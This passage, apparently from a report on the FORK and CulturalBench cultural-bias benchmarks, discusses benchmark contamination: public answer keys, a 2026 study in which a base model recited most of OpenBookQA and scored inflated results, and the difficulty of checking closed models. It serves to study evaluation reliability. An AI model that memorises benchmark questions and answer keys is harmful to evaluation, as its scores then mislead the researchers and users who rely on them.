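Anyone, including developers collecting training data, can download the questions and answers of both benchmarks. While people were writing CulturalBench questions with OpenAI's models, Chiu and colleagues used settings that did not allow the company to train on the questions. Publishing the dataset in 2024 effectively ended that protection, and a model trained since then may have seen the answers.

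*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how badly scores can be distorted when a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training. The researchers gave four base models (models without the later training that turns them into chatbots) a few solved questions and one new question from a benchmark, then let each model keep writing after it had answered. If a model wrote out other questions from the benchmark, with their options and correct answers, it had almost certainly seen them in training.

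ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 85.4% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice benchmark. The other three models reproduced none. ERNIE scored 98.6% on that benchmark, but would have scored only 14.2% if the reproduced questions were counted as wrong. The lower figure may understate its ability, since it might have answered many of those questions correctly without having memorized them. ERNIE reproduced nothing from some other benchmarks, including HellaSwag, so a leak of one benchmark doesn't show that a model has seen the rest.

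The study covered 20 benchmarks, but not FORK or CulturalBench. Its method would suit both, because their questions have fixed wording and a short list of options. A word-for-word match would be strong evidence of a leak. Finding no match would be weaker evidence against one, because a model can learn an answer without being able to recite the question.

Closed models are harder to check for contamination. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) explains that their developers do not disclose the training data, and that methods that look for signs of memorization in a model's word probabilities often work poorly on modern models. For CulturalBench, researchers could write new questions about the same customs and see whether a model's accuracy drops.

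A leak would affect the two benchmarks differently. On CulturalBench, it would make a model seem to know more customs than it does. The low scores on Hard suggest that few of the models with published results have memorized the full answer key so far. Memorizing it should let a model do well on both versions, but Qwen3-32B scored far lower on Hard than on Easy. It could still have memorized part of the key.

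A model that had memorized FORK's public files could appear culturally biased when it was only repeating the answers. The files mark the American option as correct on the underspecified questions, so the model would choose it every time, even if it did not assume an American setting in ordinary conversation. Researchers who wanted to test whether a newer model assumes an American setting by default would therefore need new underspecified questions, preferably with open answers.
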